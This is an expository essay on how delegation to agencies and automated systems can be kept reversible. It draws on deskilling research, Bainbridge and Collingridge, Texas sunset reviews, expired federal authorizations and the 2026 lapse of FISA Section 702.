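# Designing delegation so that it can be reversed

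## What it takes to take back a delegated task

Delegation means handing a task or decision to another person, body or machine while remaining responsible for it. A legislature delegates when it lets an agency write safety rules, an airline delegates when its pilots engage the autopilot, and a bank delegates when it lets software decide who gets a loan. Nearly every such arrangement has a formal way to take the task back. The legislature can repeal the statute that authorized the agency, the pilots can disconnect the autopilot, and the bank can cancel its software contract.

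An off switch or a right of repeal is worth little, though, if nobody can judge when to use it or do the work afterwards. This problem predates AI, but AI has made it more pressing because much of the law on AI relies on a human staying in charge. The European Union's AI Act, for instance, requires human oversight of high-risk systems. *The oversight paradox*, a World Economic Forum opinion piece from July 2026, argues that regulation can guarantee that a person is able to intervene, but not that the person can still tell whether intervention is warranted. It proposes testing whether that person could still do the job without the AI. It claims that in many cases today the person could not, but offers no survey to support this.

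### Reversal and the default

Reversal means taking back all or part of a delegated task or power, or giving it to someone else. It doesn't necessarily undo what the delegate has already done. A bank can take lending decisions back from its software in an afternoon, but the software may already have turned away thousands of people who deserved a loan. Bergen (2017), in *Reflections on the Reversibility of Nuclear Energy Technologies*, counts a technology as reversible only if people can both stop its further development and deployment and undo its undesirable outcomes. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a Google DeepMind framework for handing work to AI agents, use "reversibility" to mean only whether effects can be undone. They rate the reversibility of a drafted email as high and that of an executed trade or a deleted database as low. Taking a task back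 depends mostly on being able to stop the delegate, and on what happens next.

Reversibility is also a matter of degree. Verbruggen (2013), in *Revocability and reversibility in societal decision-making*, describes a range from flexibility through rigidity to preclusion, and proposes measuring how revocable an action is by the cost of revoking it. That cost changes over time, which is the most important point for delegation. Cancelling a contract may cause a week of disruption in its first month but require a year of rehiring by its fifth.

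The default is what happens if nobody acts. An ordinary statute continues until somebody gathers the votes to repeal it, and a self-renewing software subscription continues until somebody cancels it. If a delegation continues by default, whoever wants the task back has to make the effort to end it, and inattention has the same effect as consent. Making the delegation end by default shifts that effort to whoever wants it to continue.

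### The four parts of the capacity to reverse

Taking back a delegated task requires four things. There must be an occasion to reconsider, such as a date, a report or an alarm that prompts a review. Someone needs the authority to stop the arrangement, and someone needs the competence to judge whether it is working well enough. There must also be a fallback, a way to get the work done when the usual system is off, has failed or is not trusted.

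An invented housing office has six caseworkers who assess 400 applications for rent support a month. Each application takes two hours, and each caseworker has 140 hours a month, so the six can just cover the 800 hours of work. The office hands the assessments to a software system. The contract is reviewed every year, the director can end it at thirty days' notice, and one senior caseworker still assesses a sample of files by hand to compare results. Over the next three years the other five caseworkers leave, and the office does not replace them. In the fourth year, in the month of the annual review, the senior caseworker finds that the system wrongly refuses people with irregular earnings. The director accepts the finding and has the power to cancel, but renews the contract because one caseworker can assess only 70 files a month and the other 330 applicants would have to wait.

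That office kept the occasion, authority and competence to take the task back, and lost only the fallback. If it had instead stopped checking a sample by hand but kept its six caseworkers on similar work, it would have had the staff to take the task back but would never have found the error.

Lawyers can write an occasion and an authority into a statute or a contract, and both may stay unchanged for decades. Competence and fallback depend largely on people and their habits, which need upkeep. European data protection law already partly recognises this. The World Economic Forum piece notes that regulators require anyone who reviews an automated decision to have both the authority to overrule it and the knowledge to weigh the relevant data. However, a reviewer who meets that standard still cannot clear a backlog of 330 files.

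### How handing over makes taking back harder

Deskilling is the loss of a skill by people who stop practising it because a machine does the work. It usually results from many decisions rather than one bad one. In medical training, according to *AI as Teammate* (2026), each act of delegation may be reasonable, even efficient, but together they erode the skill.

When someone hands over a task because a machine does it faster or better, they stop practising it. Over months they become slower and less sure at the task, and worse at recognising a bad result. Taking it back now means retraining, delay and a period of mistakes, so it is harder than it would have been on the first day. Meanwhile the machine looks better by comparison, even if nobody has improved it, so work the person would once have kept also seems worth handing over, and they lose more practice. *The Cognitive Divergence* (2026)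 calls this the Delegation Feedback Loop and adds that as AI becomes cheaper and easier to use, people hand over tasks well within their own ability. There are also mathematical models of this loop. In *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, Huang and Vishnoi (2026) attribute the risk to the combination of reliance that follows short-run results and skill that depends on use, rather than to AI assistance itself.

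Ordinary performance figures can hide all this. Heydari (2026), in *Adaptive Complementarity in Human–AI Systems*, gives a hypothetical example in which people's scores fall from 90 to 85 when they work with a system and from 80 to 70 when they work without it. The advantage of using the system has grown from 10 points to 15, although their scores have fallen both with and without it. A manager who looked only at the gap would conclude that the system should be given more of the work.

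Designers can switch a system off faster than the people who worked with it can recover, because, as Heydari puts it, reassigning a task to a person does not immediately restore the skill. In *AI Debris*, a study of what AI systems leave behind after they are withdrawn, Frimpong (2026) adds that workflows and performance expectations also adapt to the machine, so an organisation that wants its old method back may lack skilled staff and the tacit knowledge they carried. Frimpong argues largely from mechanisms and concedes that evidence about organisations after a withdrawal is scarce.

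*AI as Teammate* is more hopeful. Of the harms it considers, it presents deskilling as the easiest to treat in principle, because people can resume the practice they gave up, and the easiest to notice, because they do worse on assessments they used to pass. Both depend on someone still running the assessments without the machine, and on people having had the skill before the handover, which newcomers who joined afterwards did not.

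### Bainbridge and the rare, hard cases

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described much of this for industrial plants and flight decks. According to Bainbridge, designers tend to see the human operator as unreliable and try to design the operator out of the system, but they leave the operator the tasks they could not think how to automate. In a plant that runs itself, those tasks are mainly handling abnormal conditions, which are rare and hard.

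An operator who takes over from an automatic system needs knowledge of the process to diagnose the fault and manual control skills to steady the plant, and both fade over years of only watching. When an experienced operator changes a setting, they make few moves and the output settles smoothly at its new level, while an inexperienced operator overshoots and the output swings around the target. After years of watching, a formerly experienced operator may have become an inexperienced one. Automation removes the easy parts of the work and can make the hard parts harder, because operators usually take over when something has already gone wrong, which requires more skill than average when they have less of it.

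Being present in the control room does not solve this. Operators of manual plants used to arrive fifteen to thirty minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing, and a person who has to take over suddenly lacks that understanding. Even a motivated person cannot keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Requiring a written log does not help much, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to fail obviously, because automatic control can hide a failure by compensating for a drift until it is beyond control, when it is too late to reconsider.

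Designers install a computer because it does the job better than the operator, and then ask the operator to check it. Bainbridge says this assignment is impossible if human judgment was not good enough for the job in the first place. The operator can at most judge whether the computer's decisions look acceptable in general.

A short period of hands-on control in every shift can help operators keep their skills, as can simulator practice where that is impractical. No simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has imagined, so training for extreme situations has to teach general strategies rather than specific responses. Automatic shutdown avoids much of the problem where shutting down is simple and inexpensive, but it is not an option for an aircraft in flight. The first monitors of automated plants had been manual operators and relied on skills that their successors would never acquire.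 The most successful systems may need the greatest spending on training, because they hardly ever require human intervention and their operators get no practice from ordinary work.

*Ironies of Automation* is a five-page paper that argues from earlier studies, some of them preliminary, and reports no new experiment. Later accidents in automated cockpits gave aviation regulators their own reasons to take its argument seriously. Tomašev and colleagues now apply that argument to AI agents. They argue that as agents take over routine work, people remain accountable for the outcome but lose the hands-on experience they would need in a crisis. Eventually, people can delegate work but cannot accurately judge the results. Junior staff also lose the narrow, repetitive tasks that build expertise.

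### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described a similar problem with whole technologies. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), Collingridge argued that while a technology is young, people can still change it but don't know enough about its harmful effects to justify doing so. By the time they know, change has become slow and expensive. Croy (1996) retells Collingridge's example of the car in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*. In 1908, changing how people built and used cars would have been easy, but nobody could foresee the air pollution or the harm from leaded petrol. By the time these effects were clear, cars were everywhere.

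Collingridge called the second half of the trap entrenchment. Technologies grow to depend on one another, so changing one means changing many. Deskilling adds a human kind of entrenchment, in which the workforce can no longer manage without the machine.

Collingridge thought it hopeless to try to escape the dilemma by predicting better, so he looked for ways to keep decisions easy to change. He advised people to prefer decisions whose mistakes do little damage, can be found quickly, and cost little to find and repair. His advice, in short, was to "keep your future options open". *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018) describes what this meant in practice: many small units instead of a few large ones, low fixed costs, several technical options kept open at once, and continued scrutiny of a technology after its adoption. The warning signs were long lead times,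 large units, high capital costs and dependence on specialised infrastructure. Collingridge found them in nuclear power, system-built tower blocks, large irrigation schemes and the American space shuttle. The main drawback of this flexibility is losing the economies of scale that a large, inflexible option offers.

The hypothetical housing office could have followed this advice by handing over half its files and keeping three caseworkers on the rest. When it wanted to cancel, those caseworkers would still have been in practice and could have assessed 210 of the 400 applications, making the month difficult but manageable.

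### The case for letting skills go

It would also have paid three extra salaries for years, perhaps for nothing. This is the core of the opposing view, which has considerable merit. People have rightly stopped practising many skills. No sensible firm employs clerks to add columns by hand in case its computers fail. Compulsory practice takes time from other work, and when the old method is worse than the new one, the people it is used on get worse service.

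*Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) adds that people deciding what to delegate should in many respects prioritize systems that free up a great deal of human judgment, even though they then lose the same narrow skill every time. Losing a technical skill may strengthen others, such as judgment and self-reflection. Heydari likewise allows that people who do less of the work themselves may become better at supervising it.

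Croy objects to Collingridge that ease of correction costs money. Someone has to decide how much to spend on it, and that depends on how frequent and severe the mistakes will be, which by Collingridge's own account nobody can know early on. The mistakes may turn out to be trivial, and when a problem is urgent, a less flexible course can be more reasonable. Croy concludes, more modestly, that some but not all of the options under development should be easy to correct.

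Keeping staff who can take the work back is a form of insurance. If three caseworkers in reserve cost 150,000 a year and the office expects to need them once in ten years, they pay for themselves only if being without them would do more than 1.5 million of damage. Croy is right that for a wholly new technology both the frequency and the damage are guesses. The damage is easier to estimate when an office delegates an existing task, because it did the work for years and has a fair idea of how much damage a month without it would do. The opposing view is also right that the old skill is only one kind of fallback. A second supplier that has rehearsed taking over the work may do as well, and a task that can safely stop for a month may need no fallback at all. The case for paying to keep the old skill is strong when the work cannot wait, nobody else can pick it up quickly, and an error does serious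 harm.

### Devices for keeping the way back open

Legislatures, regulators and operators have tried several ways to make delegation reversible. A sunset clause ends a law, agency or power on a set date unless the legislature votes to renew it (reauthorization), so the delegation comes up for review and lapses by default. Requiring people to practise the manual skill, as airline pilots do when they fly by hand, protects their competence and part of the fallback. Some organisations keep an older method in reserve, such as a sextant on a ship that uses satellite navigation. Others run drills in degraded operation, working without some of their usual systems, as when a hospital works on paper. Legal rules for stopping or replacing an AI system establish who has the authority to do so and, in the better cases, who or what takes over the work.

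Each of these devices can be fully in place and still achieve nothing. A legislature can renew every agency on its list without reviewing any of them, and a hospital can end its drill before the paper runs out. Each device should therefore be judged by whether it led anyone to seriously reconsider the delegation, and whether those people could then act on their decision.

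## State sunset laws: agencies that end unless the legislature renews them

When a legislature creates an agency to license nurses or inspect dams, it usually sets no date to review it. A sunset law sets a review date and makes closure the default. Fagan (2013), in *After the sunset*, argues that this default is the only difference between permanent and temporary legislation.

The Knee Regulatory Research Center's *There Goes the Sun* (2026) distinguishes sunset clauses from general sunset laws. A sunset clause makes a single statute expire on a set date. A general sunset law sets end dates for many agencies and requires a review of each one before its date. Congress has occasionally used sunset clauses for tax cuts and some surveillance powers, and lawmakers have begun to write them into AI laws. General sunset laws are found mostly in the states, which have used them for about fifty years.

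### Adoption and retreat

Texas was the first state to propose a sunset provision, as part of its constitution, but Colorado was the first to use one, in 1976. Baugus and Bose (2015), in *Sunset Legislation in the States*, count only three states that never had a sunset law: Iowa, Massachusetts and North Dakota. In 2010, ten states reviewed all their statutory agencies under their sunset laws, while eight reviewed only licensing and regulatory boards. Others listed particular agencies or let the legislature choose which agencies to review each time.

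By the 1990s, enthusiasm for sunset laws had faded. Mississippi, New Hampshire, North Carolina, South Carolina and Wyoming repealed theirs, and Florida did the same in 2011. Other states switched to performance audits, in which staff assess an agency that has no termination date. Ryan Quandt, an economist who studies sunset laws, explains why in a summary for the Archbridge Institute. The first round of reviews eliminated a backlog of low-value agencies. The surviving agencies then learned how to get through a review, the process became routine, and without a real chance of termination it produced only marginal gains.

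Meanwhile, each review still took several hundred to several thousand hours of work, according to Baugus and Bose, spread over two branches of government and as many as five legislative committees. O. H. Harris, a Texas senator who had served twice on the state's sunset commission, introduced a bill to abolish the commission, arguing that it had outlived its usefulness. Falling returns are a good argument for reviewing agencies less often, or for concentrating on those where something has changed. The argument for dropping the deadline altogether is weaker, since an agency that passed its first review can still go wrong later.

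### How Texas reviews an agency

Texas adopted its sunset law in 1977 and still has one of the most thorough procedures. According to the Sunset Advisory Commission's *Sunset in Texas* (2025), 134 agencies and other bodies are on the schedule for the next twelve years, an average of 22 every two years.

Suppose an agency is due to expire in 2027. It will cease to exist unless the legislature passes a bill to continue it, for at most another twelve years. By September 2025 the agency must send a self-evaluation to the Sunset Advisory Commission, which has ten legislators and two public members. In it, the agency describes its programs, supplies performance data and identifies problems. It must also list every report state law requires it to write and judge whether each is still needed.

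The commission's staff then check the agency's account and do their own research, a stage that can last until January 2027. They consult the state's budget officials and auditor and take confidential comments from the public. The law lets them attend the agency's closed meetings and read its files, including communications with its lawyers, and the commission can subpoena witnesses and records. The staff first consider whether Texas still needs the agency, then matters such as whether it duplicates another agency's work or could do its job with lighter restrictions. An ordinary audit, by contrast, checks whether an agency keeps proper accounts and obeys the law.

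The criteria now also require reviewers to assess how an agency uses and oversees AI systems, and how those systems affect its ability to do its job. No criterion covers whether the agency's staff could still do the work if they had to switch the system off. Adding one would be easy, because the staff already have the access they would need to find out.

When the staff have finished, they publish a report with recommendations. The commission holds a public hearing, where the agency responds and anyone may testify, and votes on the recommendations at a second meeting. A bill based on that vote goes to the legislature, which sits from January to June. As with any other bill, committees can rewrite it, either chamber can reject it, and the governor can veto it.

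If no bill becomes law, the agency has until September 2028 to wind up its business. It normally keeps its full powers during that year. The agency then closes and its rules expire, but its debts and contracts stay valid. The governor may name another agency to administer any remaining laws, and the state must make a reasonable effort to find new posts for displaced employees. Many sunset clauses, unlike the Texas law, don't provide for the period after a delegation ends.

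### A permanent staff

Legislators on the commission serve four-year terms, and one who has served a full term cannot go straight into another. The staff provide continuity, and because they work for the legislature, lawmakers don't have to rely on an agency's description of itself.

The staff can also see how an agency has changed over time, because their published reports go back to 1978. When they reviewed the Department of Information Resources, which helps other Texas agencies buy and secure their computer systems, they found that its contracting had improved considerably since the previous review twelve years earlier. During the legislative session, the staff follow the bills and tell commission members when an amendment departs from the commission's recommendations.

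An expiration date alone would give Texas legislators an occasion to reconsider an agency and the authority to end it. They have a few months every two years to decide on twenty or so agencies, along with the rest of their work, and they rely on the staff for much of the competence needed to judge those agencies.

### What came of 603 reviews

The Sunset Advisory Commission's *Impact of Sunset Reviews* counts 603 reviews since 1977. The legislature abolished 42 agencies and programs outright, about 7 percent of those reviewed, and abolished another 54 while transferring their work or merging them with others, which brings the total to about 16 percent. Since 2001, about 80 percent of the commission's recommendations to the legislature have become law.

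Seven percent is the rate per review, and most agencies face more than one review. If the risk were the same every time, about a quarter of agencies would have disappeared after four reviews, and about half would have disappeared, moved or merged. But the 603 include reviews of bodies that could not be abolished, such as river authorities and agencies created by the state constitution. The latest round had more of these than usual. Nine of the 12 reviewed entities listed in the Sunset Advisory Commission's *Final Results of Sunset Reviews 2024-25* (2025) were not subject to abolishment.

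Results in other states vary. Baugus and Bose collected 505 reviews from eleven states, mostly from the decade before 2015. In 104 of them, about 21 percent, the state eliminated a board or law. Ohio accounts for most of the eliminations because it reviews large numbers of small boards and ad hoc committees. Without Ohio, the rate is about 11 percent. Alaska, Arizona, Connecticut and Delaware eliminated nothing in a combined 48 reviews.

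A low rate can mean that the reviewers were timid or that the agencies were worth keeping. A more useful test is whether the findings affected what happened next. Two Texas cases from 2025 are good places to check, because the legislature failed to pass the regular sunset bill in both.

One was the Texas Lottery Commission. Staff found that its leaders had been passive in critical functions and had left the agency without a clear vision. The Sunset Advisory Commission ordered a second review, this time of the leadership and of couriers (businesses that buy lottery tickets for customers). After the agency made a series of missteps, the legislature let its sunset bill die and abolished the agency. A separate law moved the lottery to the Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation, banned couriers, capped the number of tickets a person can buy in one transaction, and gave the lottery itself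 a new expiry date in 2029. The state kept the lottery running but gave the task to a different body, which is probably what successful reversal looks like for most public services.

In 2020-21, however, the sunset staff had found that decades of taking on new or troubled programs had stretched the receiving department so far that more work could hurt its service. Having a successor can make it possible to close an agency, but somebody has to check that the successor has the capacity for the extra work.

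The Texas Ethics Commission's sunset bill also failed. Unlike the lottery agency, which then faced closure by default, the ethics agency is not subject to abolishment, so it continued operating, with its next review twelve years away. The Sunset Advisory Commission could still direct it to improve its management, but the proposed changes to its statute lapsed.

Someone also has to check that agencies carry out a review's recommendations. Texas law allows the State Auditor to examine those that need no new statute. *A Report on the Implementation of Sunset Advisory Commission Management Actions* (Texas State Auditor's Office, 2024) covers 37 such changes that agencies had reported as fully carried out. Auditors confirmed 33 and found four incomplete, including two of the San Antonio River Authority's three. The agencies' own reports were therefore mostly accurate, but the auditors mainly checked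 that new policies and processes were in place and working. They did not try to assess whether the public got better service as a result.

The commission's estimate of $1.1 billion saved or raised since 1985, or $17 for each dollar spent on its work, needs similar care. The latest round contributed $135 million over five years, nearly all of it from a forecast that Texas prisons will spend less because they will have to place inmates in rehabilitation programs faster. The forecast may prove right, but those savings have not yet occurred.

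### The claim that sunset laws make states richer

Quandt and Jones (2026) make a much larger claim in *An Iridescent Sunset*, which tests whether sunset laws affect gross domestic product (GDP) per head. The research first appeared in the *Journal of Regulatory Economics* in 2025, and the Cicero Institute's *New Research* describes the data as a panel of states from 1963 to 2022.

Their main method is difference-in-differences. If GDP per head grows by 30 percent in a state that adopts a sunset law, and by 20 percent over the same years in states without one, they attribute the extra 10 percentage points to the law. The estimate is right only if both groups would have grown at the same rate without the law. The design is called "staggered" because states adopted their laws in different years. Their second method, synthetic control, compares one adopting state at a time with a weighted average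 of other states, chosen to match that state's growth before adoption. The gap between the two after adoption is the estimated effect of the law.

Quandt reports in a summary for the Archbridge Institute that adopting sunset laws was associated with a rise in GDP per head of about 27 percent, or roughly $9,000, within ten years. The research archive that Quandt and Jones deposited lists 59.8 percent and $14,000. The percentage estimates differ by a factor of about two, so the result depends heavily on choices the researchers made.

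Even the smaller number is very hard to believe. A gain of 27 percent over ten years requires about 2.4 percentage points of extra growth every year. American GDP per head has grown by roughly 2 percent a year over the long run, so a sunset law would have to more than double a state's growth rate for a decade. Texas says its reviews have saved $1.1 billion in forty years, a total of less than $40 for each of its roughly 30 million people. Reviews may also let more people work by scrapping pointless licences, but such benefits would have to be very large to make up the difference between $40 in total and $9,000 a year.

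Other events in the adopting states probably influenced the estimates. Many of these states passed their laws in the late 1970s, for example, when an oil boom was enriching Texas, Alaska, Louisiana and Oklahoma. The results suggest that Quandt and Jones did not fully separate the effects of the laws from those of such events. When they excluded states without a good match, the average effect became meaningfully smaller. A subset of states drives the largest estimates, and some groups of adopters show small or even negative effects. Quandt reports these weaknesses openly, but is also chief economist at the Cicero Institute, which campaigns for policy changes in the states. That affiliation is a reason to look at the stricter estimates first, though not to dismiss the work.

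Quandt and Jones explain the timing more believably. The gains taper off about five years after adoption, which would fit a one-time clearing of low-value agencies and rules. Several states lost interest for roughly the same reason.

GDP is a poor measure of how well a legislature reviews its agencies. A legislature might review a dam inspectorate, find it underfunded and double its staff. That would be a good review even if it never raised the state's income, while a careless decision to close the inspectorate might look good in the figures until a dam failed. Comparisons of state budgets are also inconclusive. Baugus and Bose report that states with sunset laws spend slightly less per head than states without them, but the difference is small enough to be due to chance.

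*Analyzing the Effectiveness of State Regulatory Review* compares all fifty states on an outcome that sunset laws affect more directly, the amount of regulation. It finds that sunset provisions are the most effective form of review for reducing it. This effect is more plausible than a 27 percent rise in income, though counting rules doesn't distinguish useful ones from useless ones. For delegation, records like those Texas keeps are better evidence, because they show what the reviewers found, whether the legislature acted on it, and whether the agency then changed.

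### Tennessee's expiring rules

Using synthetic controls, Quandt and Jones found a robust gain only in Tennessee, of about $3,000 per person after the state adopted its system in 1991. Results for New Hampshire and Utah were positive but inconclusive. The Tennessee estimate is large, and it also includes the effects of anything else particular to the state, such as the growth of its car industry.

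Most states with a sunset law set expiry dates only for agencies, but Tennessee also sets them for the rules that agencies issue. Each new rule expires within a year unless the legislature explicitly renews it.

This brings the review much closer to the delegated decision. A Texas agency might issue a bad rule a year after its sunset review and not face another full review for eleven years. In Tennessee, the legislature has to approve the rule while people still remember why the agency wanted it and before businesses have spent years adjusting to it. But legislators who face hundreds of rules each year will be tempted to renew them in a batch, making the vote a formality. Quandt therefore recommends real votes on renewal and no automatic extensions, and argues that expiry dates on rules help only when they lead to genuine oversight by the legislature.

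### A bargaining chip

Baugus and Bose consider why so many legislatures keep paying for sunset reviews even though they renew most agencies. The official explanation is that reviews improve government, and a cynical one is that they let politicians claim to be holding government to account. Baugus and Bose also suggest that sunset dates give legislatures power over governors.

Suppose a legislature wants a licensing board to drop a training requirement, and the governor likes the board as it is. If the board has no expiry date, the governor can veto the legislature's bill and the board keeps the requirement. An expiry date means the governor needs a bill too, because the board will close without one. The legislature can then put its change in the renewal bill, and vetoing that bill would also end the board. The Mercatus Center's summary of *Sunset Legislation in the States* describes this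 as making the legislature's veto power credible.

On this reading, sunset reviews can change an agency a great deal even if it survives every one. Baugus and Bose's small sample of fifteen cases, which they call nonscientific, is consistent with this. Seven agencies were renewed with significant changes or recommendations and five without, while the legislature abolished two bodies and deferred one decision. The 80 percent of Texas recommendations that became law may have done so partly because legislators could attach them to renewal bills that had to pass.

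A lobbyist who could never get their own bill through the legislature may be able to add a paragraph favoring a client to a renewal bill. The harder an agency is to do without, the less leverage an expiry date gives legislators, because the threat to close the agency is less believable. Texas could close its lottery agency, but nobody expects it to release its prisoners because a sunset bill failed, so legislators gain less leverage over the prison system than over a board of cosmetologists.

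### When a law should be temporary

Gersen (2007), in *Temporary Legislation*, argues more broadly that laws with expiry dates should be the rule rather than the exception in certain well-specified areas of policy, while accepting that they may have harmful political effects. The article considers how automatic expiry affects the information legislators have, as well as their politics.

The argument from information is strongest where lawmakers have to act before they know much, as in Collingridge's dilemma. If they cannot predict what a new technology will do, they can use an expiry date to schedule a second decision for a time when there is some evidence. Somebody has to collect that evidence in the meantime, or the legislature will know little more at the expiry date than it did when it set the limit.

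The sunset date also has to come early enough that the delegation can still be reversed. Fagan examines how a temporary law can keep having effects after it expires. A factory that installed new equipment to comply with a five-year rule, for instance, is unlikely to remove it in year six. Similarly, an agency that delegates work under a temporary law and dismisses its own staff before the law expires is unlikely to take the work back.

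Temporary laws have drawbacks even when they work well. People making twenty-year investments dislike rules that may expire after five, and legislatures spend time renewing laws that nobody questions. An expiry date is most useful when lawmakers expect to learn something that could change their minds.

### Federal programs that outlive their authorizations

Federal funding laws show the risk of setting deadlines that have no consequence. Congress typically funds a program through two kinds of law. An authorization of appropriations gives guidance on how much money the program should have, often for a set number of years, and an appropriation provides the money. A third law usually creates the agency itself, and that law may never expire.

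An agency therefore still exists after its authorization runs out, and Congress can still give it money. House and Senate rules may stop members from considering an appropriation that lacks a current authorization, but Congress has often waived or suspended those rules. The Congressional Budget Office's *Expired and Expiring Authorizations of Appropriations* (2026) counts 1,447 authorizations that had expired before fiscal year 2026 began. It links 512 of them to $494 billion of appropriations for that year. The office's figures for 2022 show fewer expired authorizations and less money.

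| Fiscal year | Expired authorizations | Linked to funding that year | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 1,118 | 422 | $461 billion |
| 2024 | 1,264 | 491 | $516 billion |
| 2026 | 1,447 | 512 | $494 billion |

Authorizations without a linked amount may still be funded, because the Congressional Budget Office counts money only where it can trace a clear connection in the legislative texts. According to its *Expired and Expiring Authorizations of Appropriations for Fiscal Year 2024*, 49 percent of the expired authorizations it identified had lapsed at least a decade earlier, the oldest in 1980. Nearly two-thirds of the linked money went to activities whose authorizations had expired more than ten years before.

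Congress exercises some oversight of these programs when it sets their budgets each year. But deciding how much money a program should get is a narrower task than reviewing whether it should exist or work differently, and the expiry date was supposed to prompt that broader review. Once members know the money will come anyway, a committee can put off the review for years with few consequences.

*The Case for Contingent Regulatory Sunsets* (Manns, 2025) proposes that inspectors general, the watchdogs inside federal agencies, check the costs and benefits of economically significant federal rules after they take effect. These checks could supply some of the missing scrutiny, and they would start with a pilot study to find out whether they are worthwhile.

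If Congress enforced the federal deadlines by refusing to fund every program with an expired authorization, it would cut off hundreds of billions of dollars of activity, much of it presumably useful, because committees had missed a date. Members waive the rule partly to avoid this. Texas made its deadline easier to enforce by giving a closing agency a year to wind down and letting the governor transfer its remaining duties to another agency.

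## Section 702: a surveillance power that expired and kept running

Section 702 of the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) lets intelligence agencies collect the calls, emails and messages of foreigners abroad from American phone and internet companies. Its expiry date is stricter than the funding deadlines that Congress routinely waives, because the law is repealed automatically if Congress does nothing. That happened on June 12, 2026, but the agencies kept collecting under a clause that lets them continue until March 2027.

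### What Congress delegated

Under the original 1978 Act, the government generally has to show a judge probable cause that each person it wants to monitor is a foreign power, such as a government, or an agent of one. Congress had not meant this system to cover foreigners abroad, as the House Intelligence Committee (2023) recounts. But by 2008 many of them were using American internet services, and the Act's 1970s definitions no longer matched that intent.

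Section 702 replaced the individual order with a yearly approval of the rules. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026), a legal briefing for members of Congress, describes the procedure. The Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence send a certification to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which works largely in secret. The certification sets out how agencies will choose targets, limit what they keep about Americans, and search what they have collected. The court can approve it for up to a year. Agencies then pick the targets themselves and send companies directives to hand over the communications. According to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), a news digest, the official estimate for 2025 was 349,823 targets.

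Suppose analysts target an arms dealer in Istanbul who exchanges emails with a cousin in Ohio. The cousin's emails to the dealer also go into the database, and an FBI agent can later search it for the cousin's name with internal FBI approval but no warrant. Most of the debate in Congress is about searches like this.

The 2008 law was due to expire at the end of 2012. Its predecessor, the Protect America Act of 2007, was a stopgap that lasted about six months. An expiry date made it easier for lawmakers to vote for a broad and mostly secret power before they knew how agencies would use it, since Congress would have to review it later.

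### What the renewals changed

Congress renewed Section 702 four times up to 2024, not counting an extension of a few weeks around New Year 2018.

| Renewal | New expiry date | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| December 2012 | December 31, 2017 | None except the date |
| January 2018 | December 31, 2023 | Court-approved rules for searches; a court order before the FBI reads the results of some searches about Americans in ordinary criminal cases |
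| December 2023 | April 19, 2024 | None except the date; Congress put the extension in the annual defense bill |
| April 2024 | April 20, 2026 | Stricter FBI approval for searches about Americans; more companies obliged to help |

The 2024 law, the Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act, made the most changes. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 Sunset, Authorization, and Potential Extension* (2024), the bill that the House passed required a supervisor to approve nearly every FBI search about an American and barred the FBI's political appointees from giving that approval. A search for an elected official or a journalist needed the deputy director's approval. The bill also banned searches meant only to find evidence of a crime, with some exceptions. An amendment to require a warrant failed in the House on a 212–212 tie.

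House Intelligence Committee Democrats (2026) credit the law with more than fifty reforms. Goitein (2026), testifying for the Brennan Center for Justice, an advocacy group that wants a warrant requirement, objected that it also let the government compel help from a "dizzying range" of companies and organizations. Both descriptions are fair, because Congress tightened the rules for searching the data and also widened the group of companies the government could demand it from.

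The FBI reported that searches about Americans fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 5,518 in 2024, then rose to 7,413 in 2025. About half of the fall came in 2023, before the new law but while Congress was debating renewal, so the approaching deadline may itself have had some effect. The figures depend on what the FBI counts as a search, which later became a serious problem.

June 2026 was the first time Congress missed the deadline for renewing Section 702 and did not renew it within hours. Accounts often describe it as the first time Section 702 expired, including EPIC's *FISA Section 702 Almost Certain to Expire After House Votes Against Extension* (2026) and DiMolfetta's *Surveillance authority nears historic lapse as House deadlock meets intelligence leadership fight* (2026). Others count a gap of a few hours in 2024. That year's deadline was April 19. The Senate passed the renewal by 60 votes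 to 34 shortly after midnight, and President Biden signed it later on April 20. No renewal was in force in between, but the court had reportedly approved a new certification two weeks earlier, so collection had a legal basis throughout.

### How the law expired in 2026

As the April 20 deadline neared, House leaders tried to extend the law without changes. Senator Ron Wyden's office, in *Wyden on FISA Surveillance* (2026), called it an old tactic to wait until a week before expiry, say there is no time for debate, and then hold the vote. Wyden, an Oregon Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, has sought a warrant requirement for years. House leaders' attempt failed, and Congress extended the deadline by ten days.

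On April 29 the House passed a three-year renewal by 235 votes to 191, but the bill stalled in the Senate. The next day both chambers agreed on a further 45 days, the House by 261 votes to 111. This moved the expiry date to June 12.

Michigan Public's *A key U.S. spy tool has lapsed* (2026) reports that a three-year deal with moderate reforms and no warrant requirement then seemed possible. In early June, President Trump chose Bill Pulte, a housing official known for attacking the president's perceived enemies, as acting Director of National Intelligence. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, compared the choice to giving a machine gun to a five-year-old. Democrats who had always supported the program refused to renew it because Pulte would be in charge of much of it.

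A renewal failed to advance in the Senate early on June 5. On June 11 the House rejected a short extension by 198 votes to 218. Roll Call's *House vote puts surveillance authority on path to lapse* (2026) reports that seven Democrats voted for it and 19 Republicans voted against it, some of the Republicans because it lacked a warrant requirement. Members then left for recess, and the law expired at the end of the next day.

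Many of those who let Section 702 lapse did not want to end it. Some wanted a warrant requirement, others wanted a different intelligence chief, and both groups judged that they could safely wait.

### The clause that kept collection going

They could do so because of a transition clause, which governs what happens after a law expires. The 2008 law keeps any order, authorization or directive issued under Section 702 in effect until its own expiry date. The court had approved the latest yearly certification on March 17, 2026, so the agencies could continue for about nine months after Congress's permission ran out, with the court still supervising them.

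This grace period limits the harm from a missed vote, as does the year that Texas gives a closing agency. But the Texas agency's staff know from the start of that year that it is closing, whereas nobody in Washington treated June 2026 as the start of a closure. In July, Roll Call's *Where has all the FISA fire gone?* (2026) quoted one Republican calling the program "sort of dark, it's not really dark" and found that lawmakers had moved on to other business, in part because collection had continued.

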